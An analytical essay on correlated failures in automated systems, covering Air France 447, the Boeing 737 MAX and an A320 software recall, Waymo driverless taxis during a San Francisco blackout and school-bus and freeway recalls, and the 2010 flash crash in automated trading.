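Besides having different software, newer aircraft have spent fewer years in service, have better navigation equipment, and may fly for different airlines. The airline could matter a great deal. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 3.09. Airlines based in Africa had 7.86, and those in North Asia had 0.16. These gaps are larger than the one between the third and fourth generations of aircraft. If older jets fly disproportionately for airlines with weaker training or worse runways, comparing generations overstates the safety benefit of the newer aircraft. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes a notable part of the improvement to regulation, training and safety culture.

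Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, as its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Two of its choices favour the newer group. It left out the June 2025 crash of an Air India 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. It also places the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation because the aircraft lacks full fly-by-wire, so two crashes that automation helped cause count against the less automated group.

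These choices matter because a rate of 0.04 represents fewer than ten accidents in the whole decade. If each generation made about 150 million flights in that time, moving the two MAX crashes into the fourth generation and adding the 787 crash would change its rate to about 0.06 and the older generation's to about 0.13. The fourth generation would still have about half the older one's rate, even on assumptions chosen to make it look bad.

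The types of accident that declined provide better evidence. Envelope protection should mainly prevent loss of control in flight, and Airbus finds that the rate of such fatal accidents was 91 per cent lower in the fourth generation than in the third. Accidents in which a jet ran off the runway were only 60 per cent less common. If the newer jets were safer only because better airlines flew them, both kinds should have fallen by similar proportions. The comparison is imperfect because the figures cover each generation's whole life, and the third generation's include the 1980s, when training was less developed. Still, envelope protection probably explains much of the difference.

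The other large drop had little to do with replacing pilots. Crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87 per cent rarer in the third generation than in the second. Airbus credits navigation displays and a system that warns of approaching terrain. Both support the pilot's decisions, and when the terrain alarm sounds, the pilot still has to climb.

### Air France 447

Envelope protection depends on sensors, and the computers withdraw it when the readings become inconsistent. That happened on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

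At about two in the morning, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. Ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The aircraft was otherwise working normally. The pilots could have kept it safe by holding a known nose angle and power setting until the readings returned, which took only 29 seconds on the left-side display.

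The copilot who was flying moved the stick almost fully from side to side and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA attributed these excessive movements to startle and emotional shock. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The copilot applied full power and kept pulling back. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had stalled and was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute.

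The stall warning then stopped, though the stall had worsened. Designers had programmed the computers to reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning depended on those readings. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

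The accident closely resembles the handover failure Bainbridge described, but it is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the crew's skill. The copilots had never been taught manual handling, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed, at high altitude, so they could not have lost those skills. Their work also gave them few chances to learn them. In the previous six months, the copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings, and his colleague had flown 204 hours and made nine. An internal review at Air France had already found that the piloting abilities of long-haul and newly trained pilots were "sometimes poor".

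There had been warnings about the equipment too. Air France was replacing the probes with a newer model and had modified its first aircraft the day before flight 447 took off. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had studied earlier icing incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory. Crews in those incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure, but this did not lead to better training. More broadly, the BEA criticised the safety rules for assuming that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. One surprise could prevent both, because pilots who had lost control of the flight path could not work out why.

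### What happens to pilots' skills

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, published in 2014, NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how well such skills survive. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

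Two years later, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported less reassuring results for hand control, from a test in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, followed the path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies' findings are compatible, since a pilot can become less precise and still fly acceptably. Neither study reproduced the shock of a sudden failure at night, but Casner's result fits Air France 447 well, because the crew's most damaging mistake was never recognising the stall.

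Regulators have responded mainly by requiring or encouraging practice. The BEA recommended compulsory exercises in manual handling and stall recovery, including at high altitude. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise full stalls and flight with unreliable airspeed in simulators. The drawback of practising on real flights is that pilots use the less precise method with passengers on board to maintain the skill for emergencies.

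Most accidents do not fit Bainbridge's prediction that they would cluster at the handover. The most common accidents IATA recorded in 2025 were tail strikes, landing-gear problems, runway excursions and damage on the ground. That was only the second year in which it recorded no loss of control in flight. The prediction fits the deadliest accidents better. ICAO, which classifies accidents differently, attributed nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to loss of control, although that label also covers cases that began with weather or mechanical failure.

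### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, crews struggled with software that kept intervening. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. To counter this, it added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

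On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain brought it back up with a switch on the control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He countered it more than twenty times, then handed over to the first officer, who used the switch less forcefully. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, from HeraldNet, reports that a similar malfunction brought down a second MAX in Ethiopia five months later, killing 157. That crew did switch off the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand.

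Bellamy (2019) summarises the Indonesian investigators' 322-page report, which lists 89 findings and no single cause. The findings include a misaligned sensor, poor fault reporting by pilots, missing training, and weak oversight of the design by Boeing and the FAA. The reporting failure was especially serious. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, switched off the tail motor and landed safely, but their written report left out much of what happened.

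That earlier flight shows that people could sometimes rescue the aircraft, but the crashes were not mainly a problem of flying skill. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they did not know existed while several alarms were sounding. Arkansas Online (2019) reports that investigators blamed false assumptions about how pilots would respond. The airspeed procedure on flight 447 relied on the same kind of assumption. In both cases the official safety analysis depended on quick, correct action by a pilot, and nobody had adequately tested how surprised crews would behave.

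The MAX accidents support both Perrow's warning about added safeguards and Bainbridge's about designers' mistakes, but neither complexity nor coupling made the accidents unavoidable. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how far and how often it could act. A cheaper choice in the original design would have had the same effect.

Every MAX had the flaw, but only a bad sensor reading triggered it, so the aircraft did not all fail together. Five months passed between the crashes. A US congressional committee later revealed that in December 2018 the FAA had estimated the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected it. The agency had reminded pilots of the existing emergency procedure and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

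### The A320 software recall

A similar situation ended much better on 30 October 2025, when JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). According to preliminary data in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The dive probably happened while control was passing from one flight-control computer to another.

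Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. The company traced the weakness to one software version, L104, running on one type of computer. In its alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version before the next flight. Earlier software on the same computer was not affected, and neither was any version on the other type of computer that A320s use. Airbus had listed L104 as part of its "Safety Beyond Standard" programme, so this appears to be another safety upgrade that created a new hazard. EASA also says that a software update introduced the weakness.

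EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the original emergency order, warns that in the worst case the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, could move without a command and with enough force to overload the aircraft's structure. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 were left to fix (Airbus, 2025). Regulators barred the affected aircraft from carrying passengers until the work was done, which took a few hours for most of them. As ch-aviation points out, regulators did not ground the whole type. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the labour at three hours and $255 per aircraft. Of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft within the order's scope, only about 550 needed the work.

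The recall was quick partly because engineers could go back to an older version. Boeing had no earlier MCAS design it could simply reinstall. The variety within the A320 fleet also helped, since airlines could keep flying aircraft with other software or computers.

Luck also played a part. If each of the 6,000 aircraft flew four times a day, they made almost 700,000 flights with the weakness between the JetBlue incident and the order. The trigger normally affected one aircraft at a time, so the first failure gave warning of the risk to the rest. A strong solar storm might have threatened many aircraft at once, though it is unclear how likely that was. The explanation is provisional. US investigators list the software design as a possible contributing factor, and EASA still used similar wording in July 2026.

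Airlines sometimes protect themselves by delaying updates. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US carriers avoided newer navigation software because of its bugs. One fault could disconnect the automatic flight guidance during an aborted landing (CBS News, *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*). The FAA concluded that the problem was not a safety hazard (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*). Waiting lets other operators discover the faults first, but it also leaves the airline without the update's fixes.

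### Why failures led to lower risk

In the cases of Air France 447, the MAX and the A320 recall, many aircraft shared a weakness, but the trigger struck them one at a time. This gives the industry time to learn from one failure before the next. Because the aircraft in a fleet are so alike, what engineers learn from one, and the repair they devise, can be applied to thousands. Regulators can also ground a suspect design while engineers study it, since an aircraft on the ground is safe. Grounding is expensive, but it does not create a second emergency, as switching off a hospital's computers might.

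Learning still requires institutions that use that time. Investigators such as the BEA look for causes without assigning legal blame, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes, and flight recorders provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. But the system is patchy. IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as international rules require, and only 19 per cent in Africa. Before both Air France 447 and Lion Air 610, other crews had survived the same kind of failure, but the people who could have acted on those incidents either did not receive a full account or did too little in response.

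When regulators certify a design, they can catch a flaw before passengers are exposed to it. The weak point of certification in these cases was the engineers' assumption that pilots could take over whenever needed. Simulator drills can test that assumption if they reproduce the right conditions. The copilots of flight 447 had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year, but not at cruising altitude. Routine inspections were unlikely to reveal this gap. The BEA calculated that French authorities carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, for 350,000 flights, and crews behave differently when they know an inspector is watching.

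Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, regulators from several countries tested how airline pilots with different levels of experience handled the relevant failures in a simulator, using the revised software and procedures. The original approval had relied largely on assumptions about how ordinary crews would respond.

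## Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi replaces its driver completely, and nobody on board is expected to take over. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the best-documented fleet. In aviation, a weakness shared by thousands of aircraft usually caused trouble in one of them at a time, but taxis in the same city can all run into the same closed road or power cut on the same evening, and they all rely on the same remote staff for help.

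### Fewer crashes than human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, or 95 per cent fewer. It reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 3 serious crashes and 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 and 1,020.

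The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo's researchers raise the human rate for crashes with any injury. They also weight the human rate by how much Waymo drives in each area. If 60 per cent of its miles were in a district where people have 6 crashes per million miles, and 40 per cent were in one where they have 2, the weighted human rate would be 4.4.

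The adjustments explain only part of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The gap would disappear only if the benchmark overstated the human rate by a factor of more than five. The figure for serious crashes has no such correction. It rests on only about three crashes, but 58 would be expected at the human rate, and a difference that large is not plausibly due to chance.

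Waymo's research team developed the method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent rarer than with human drivers. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, but the mileage figures come from the company.

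Insurance data also suggest that driverless taxis are safer. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general. The reduction was 90 per cent when compared with people driving recent models, so little of Waymo's advantage comes from having newer cars.

Other differences are harder to remove. The average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. Sober professionals would be a tougher standard, but Waymo says no public data exist on the crash rates of human taxi drivers. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day. The effect on safety depends, too, on which trips the taxis replace. At the reported rates, injury crashes would increase only if Waymo drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile it displaced, but a ride that replaces a bus journey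 may add risk.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national death rate in Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A record of no deaths over that distance would be barely enough to show that Waymo was no worse, and one death would make the result inconclusive. For this reason, Waymo does not publish a separate death rate. It has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations cover only crashes that people have had, and software may cause deaths in ways that people would not.

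The crash rate also leaves out harm that involves no contact. Waymo excludes crashes that its cars may have contributed to without touching anything, because police data exclude such vehicles too. If a stopped taxi delays an ambulance, the statistics don't include the delay.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic signals out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They can cross without help, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Remote staff respond with guidance, while the software continues to drive the car.

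Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a queue formed, and cars waited in the road for answers. The stopped cars made the existing congestion worse.

The most detailed public figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city filed with the state's robotaxi regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the outage area stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per car. Some accounts mention 1,500 stalled taxis, which confuses stops with cars. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. That left as many as 64 cases in which people had to retrieve the car, and Waymo later counted 62 retrievals.

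Human drivers also sat in traffic for more than two minutes that evening, so not all of these stoppages were software failures. The city accepts that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the taxis from that of the blackout, but its records show 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six during all of the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 an undercount because staff were too busy to write everything down.

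Some incidents directly affected emergency services. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m., a Waymo was blocking traffic, and they had to move it to make room for other crews. An ambulance dispatched at 5.14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. City staff phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services about that car at 5.28, and at 5.55 they were still asking when a recovery team would come. The filing gives no information about what happened to the patient. Another taxi blocked a fire engine on its way to a second fire. Another engine had already reached that fire, which limited the damage.

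Dispatchers phoned the hotline 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Emergency calls from the public were about 40 per cent above average, largely for reasons unrelated to Waymo, so the hotline calls took up dispatchers' time when the city most needed it. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

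Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park, but most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m. Regulators can ground an airliner safely because it is already at an airport, but a taxi has to find somewhere to stop, and in a traffic jam it may not be able to reach the kerb.

### Why asking for help failed

Asking a person to check an unusual junction is a sensible precaution for one car, because it takes a few seconds and may prevent a collision. Waymo introduced the checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. But they depend on cars needing help at different times.

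According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026. If each car normally drives for an hour between requests and an operator takes one minute to answer, about 49 of the 70 operators are busy at any moment, and hardly any car has to wait. If a blackout made the 829 cars in San Francisco send a request after every 15 minutes of driving, while the rest of the fleet carried on as before, the fleet would need about 87 operators. With only 70, each request would take about seven minutes, including the wait. About 260 of the 829 cars would be stopped at any moment, and cars in Phoenix would wait just as long if they used the same queue.

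The request intervals and the one-minute answer are assumptions, but the sudden jump from almost no waiting to long delays is typical of queues. A company could watch its operators cope comfortably for years without seeing how close they were to their limit. In this example, the long waits would disappear with 90 operators or a quarter fewer requests.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor handling of the queue made matters worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that some taxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case. Smith labels part of this as speculation. He adds that a power cut could also take down the mobile network, in which case cars might be unable to reach an operator at all.

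Smith's more basic objection is to what a car does while it waits. When a driverless car cannot continue, it should reach a safe state by itself, such as being parked at the kerb. Engineers call this state a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably still dependent on people, and that the industry should classify it that way.

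The failure was foreseeable. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for emergencies of this kind. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, the city's dispatchers called the company's hotline five times during another emergency. They spent a total of 38 minutes on the calls and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

After the blackout, Waymo sent its cars a software update that tells them about regional power cuts, so that they hesitate less at dark junctions. This shortens the queue by reducing human checking, which is a reasonable trade if the cars are good at crossing dark junctions. The company also changed its staffing for large incidents, gave its hotline staff more training and began to sort requests by urgency. But the county transportation authority reports that at a hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to tell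 the city how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the extra capacity would be ready (SFCTA, 2026). They also would not commit to connecting the fire department's alerts about areas to avoid with Waymo's software.

From July 2026, a California law required companies to connect emergency services to a human operator within 30 seconds. This should reduce waits on the hotline, but the car still has to be moved after the call is answered. San Francisco has also asked the state to require emergency plans and joint exercises, including some on the road. An exercise in which hundreds of cars request help at once would test the new arrangements before the next blackout.

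### The school-bus fault

The cars shared a help desk during the blackout. They also share software, and in autumn 2025 a new version made them drive past stopped school buses. US traffic laws generally require drivers to wait while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The cars already had a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Neither the rule nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous by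 itself, so this is a small example of the unplanned interactions that Perrow described.

All 3,067 cars capable of driverless operation had the fault. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. They corrected the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. By then, Waymo had received 12 citations and knew of no collisions related to the fault. It issued a formal recall in December, which for a software fault means a notice and an update rather than a return to the factory.

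Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told regulators of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By late January the district had documented 23 in total, according to Education Week (2026), and the National Transportation Safety Board had opened its own investigation.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after the fix was complete. The fix therefore did not eliminate the problem. But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the investigation continued for almost a year afterwards, so most incidents could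 fall in the later period even if each car had become much less likely to pass a bus.

To settle the matter, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the fix. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. The violation rate would also allow a comparison with human drivers, who pass school buses illegally too. When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars were now better than people in this situation. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo also says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is a good sign, although schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation.

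### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. Within a year it had restricted or stopped these rides three times because its cars kept driving into closed lanes.

The first cases were in Phoenix, where one Waymo car drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and had updated them all by 29 June.

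The problem returned in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo released another update on 6 November. Three days later, three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

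On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the department's finding that the operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Before returning, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company may continue testing with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets.

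On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no final remedy for it by the end of the month. The other concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Waymo had already updated the software for that fault.

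The freeway incidents happened in groups, with five cars on one day, seven on another and three on a third, which is typical of correlated failure. Grouping alone does not prove that the software was to blame, because a badly marked closure can also mislead several human drivers in one night. But Waymo itself traced the May incidents to the software, and every car with that software was liable to make the same mistake at the same cones.

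Waymo's excellent crash rates exclude freeways, so they do not address the regulator's concern. The company says its freeway mileage is still too small for a comparison, and the recall report gives no figure for how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The eleven incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries, which is welcome but weak evidence, because so small a sample is compatible with a true collision risk of nearly one in four per incursion. The people at risk include construction workers on foot, so a single collision at freeway speed could be fatal.

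### One driver for the whole fleet

Defenders of driverless cars often point out that when one car makes a mistake, engineers can correct all of them. The recalls show that Waymo can update its whole fleet within about two weeks, but also that a fast correction can be incomplete. Closed-lane incidents recurred after the April measures, the June recall and the 6 November update. Their causes varied and included missing a ramp sign and misjudging a row of cones, so each correction may have worked for the situation that prompted it without preparing the cars for the next one.

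Fast updates also bring risk. Waymo tests each release before using it, but it missed the school-bus fault, which one update introduced. Its crash figures combine every software version since the service began, and the company says that splitting them up would leave too little data for reliable comparisons. A new version could therefore perform worse in some rare situation for months before the overall crash rate changed.

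Waymo's most reliable remedy has been to keep its cars out of situations they handle badly. It did this on freeways. It also tightened its limits on driving in bad weather after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, a problem described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The tighter limits were introduced while engineers worked on a permanent fix. Such restrictions cause little disruption as long as human drivers and other routes are available. They are less useful when a hazard arises without warning and the cars are already in the middle of it, as in the blackout.

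So far, the known harm from shared failures is small compared with the reported reduction in crashes. In the San Francisco area alone, Waymo's figures imply about 500 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, including about 30 fewer serious ones. The blackout delayed an ambulance, obstructed fire crews and held up buses, one of them for 41 minutes. Even if the delay to the ambulance caused serious harm, it would take many such blackouts to cancel the benefit. On the evidence to date, replacing human taxi drivers with Waymo's software has made city streets safer.

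A larger emergency could change that balance. In its filing, San Francisco mentions the 1906 earthquake and the fires that followed, and asks what would happen if stalled taxis blocked evacuation routes. An earthquake could cut both power and mobile service over a wider area and for longer, and the city might by then have several times as many driverless cars. Waymo can hire more operators and recovery crews as it grows, but the streets will stay the same width. Harm could then rise much faster than the number of cars, because traffic that can get past one stalled taxi would be blocked by three side by side.

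The city also expects several more companies to start driverless services. If they write their own software, a fault like the one with school buses would probably affect only one fleet. A blackout would still affect all of them at once, and if they staff their remote teams as Waymo did, several queues could overflow on the same evening.

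## Automated trading

Trading programs respond to one another's orders faster than a person can read a price, so they can overwhelm a market in seconds, whereas Waymo's remote staff fell behind over several hours.

Trading programs differ in what they decide. A pension fund that wants to sell a billion dollars' worth of shares can use an execution algorithm, which splits the sale into thousands of small orders and chooses when and where to send each one. A market-making algorithm offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and its owner earns the difference, called the spread. An arbitrage algorithm compares related assets, such as a stock-index future in Chicago and the index's shares in New York, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. People still choose the strategy, but a program replaces the trader who would have carried it out.

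Arbitrage also ties markets together. When the future falls, arbitrage programs buy it and sell the shares, so the fall reaches New York within milliseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, and people can keep the fall from spreading only if they have arranged in advance for trading to stop.

### Lower costs on ordinary days

The spread is a cost to everyone who invests. It fell sharply in the United States after 2000, but the smallest permitted price step did too, so the trend alone is weak evidence about the effect of algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, uses a better test. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began using software instead of clerks to update its best quoted prices. This encouraged algorithmic trading, which depends on current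 prices. The exchange introduced the software for different shares at different dates.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld compared shares before and after their switch and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large companies, but they found no clear effect for small ones. They noted that markets were calm in 2003 and left open whether the benefit would last through a turbulent period.

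Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found in 2018 that when a single share's price moved violently, high-frequency traders, the fastest firms, on balance traded against the move and cushioned it. But these firms added to the pressure when several shares moved violently together, so investors lose this support when the whole market is under stress.

Some of the speed is also wasteful. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange and found that firms raced to trade against an out-of-date quote about once a minute in a typical large share. These races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent, so investors could keep most of the benefits of automation in a slower market.

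### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The most famous failure began in the E-mini, a future that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a joint investigation by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures respectively. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, when markets were already nervous that day, a mutual-fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings. The algorithm it used targeted sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

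The rule used heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But fast traders were buying contracts and quickly selling them to one another. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an early version of the study, called this "hot potato" trading. The joint report found that in 14 seconds these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. If such trading doubled a minute's volume from 20,000 contracts to 40,000, the algorithm would sell 3,600 in the next minute instead of 1,800, even though no buyer had appeared who would hold the contracts.

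The same fund group had sold as many contracts before, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

No group of middlemen could hold that much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts from trading on the previous three days, when those accounts made about a third of all trades by volume. Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Traders who could buy futures and sell shares against them took most of this surplus, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 28 seconds past 2.45, buyers' standing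 orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level that morning.

At that moment the Chicago exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, as it did whenever a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. The exchange then set a new opening price by auction, and the E-mini began to recover.

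Individual shares kept falling. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop after an extreme price move so that staff could check what was happening. This was a sensible precaution for one firm, but many withdrew at once, so sell orders were matched with placeholder quotes, some as low as one cent, which market makers had posted only to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3.08 most prices had recovered.

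### The dispute over causes

The seller, Waddell & Reed, rejected the blame. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports the firm's argument that its trades were about 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbed such an amount with ease. The percentage is about right but misleading, because volume counts a contract again each time one fast trader passes it to another. The sale was also more than ten times the most that all the middlemen in the E-mini together held at once.

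Analysts also disagreed about how aggressively the algorithm sold. The data company Nanex argued that the algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were the kind that execute immediately at the best available price. They also suggested that arbitrage between the E-mini future and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, which would have left the E-mini without its main outlet for selling pressure.

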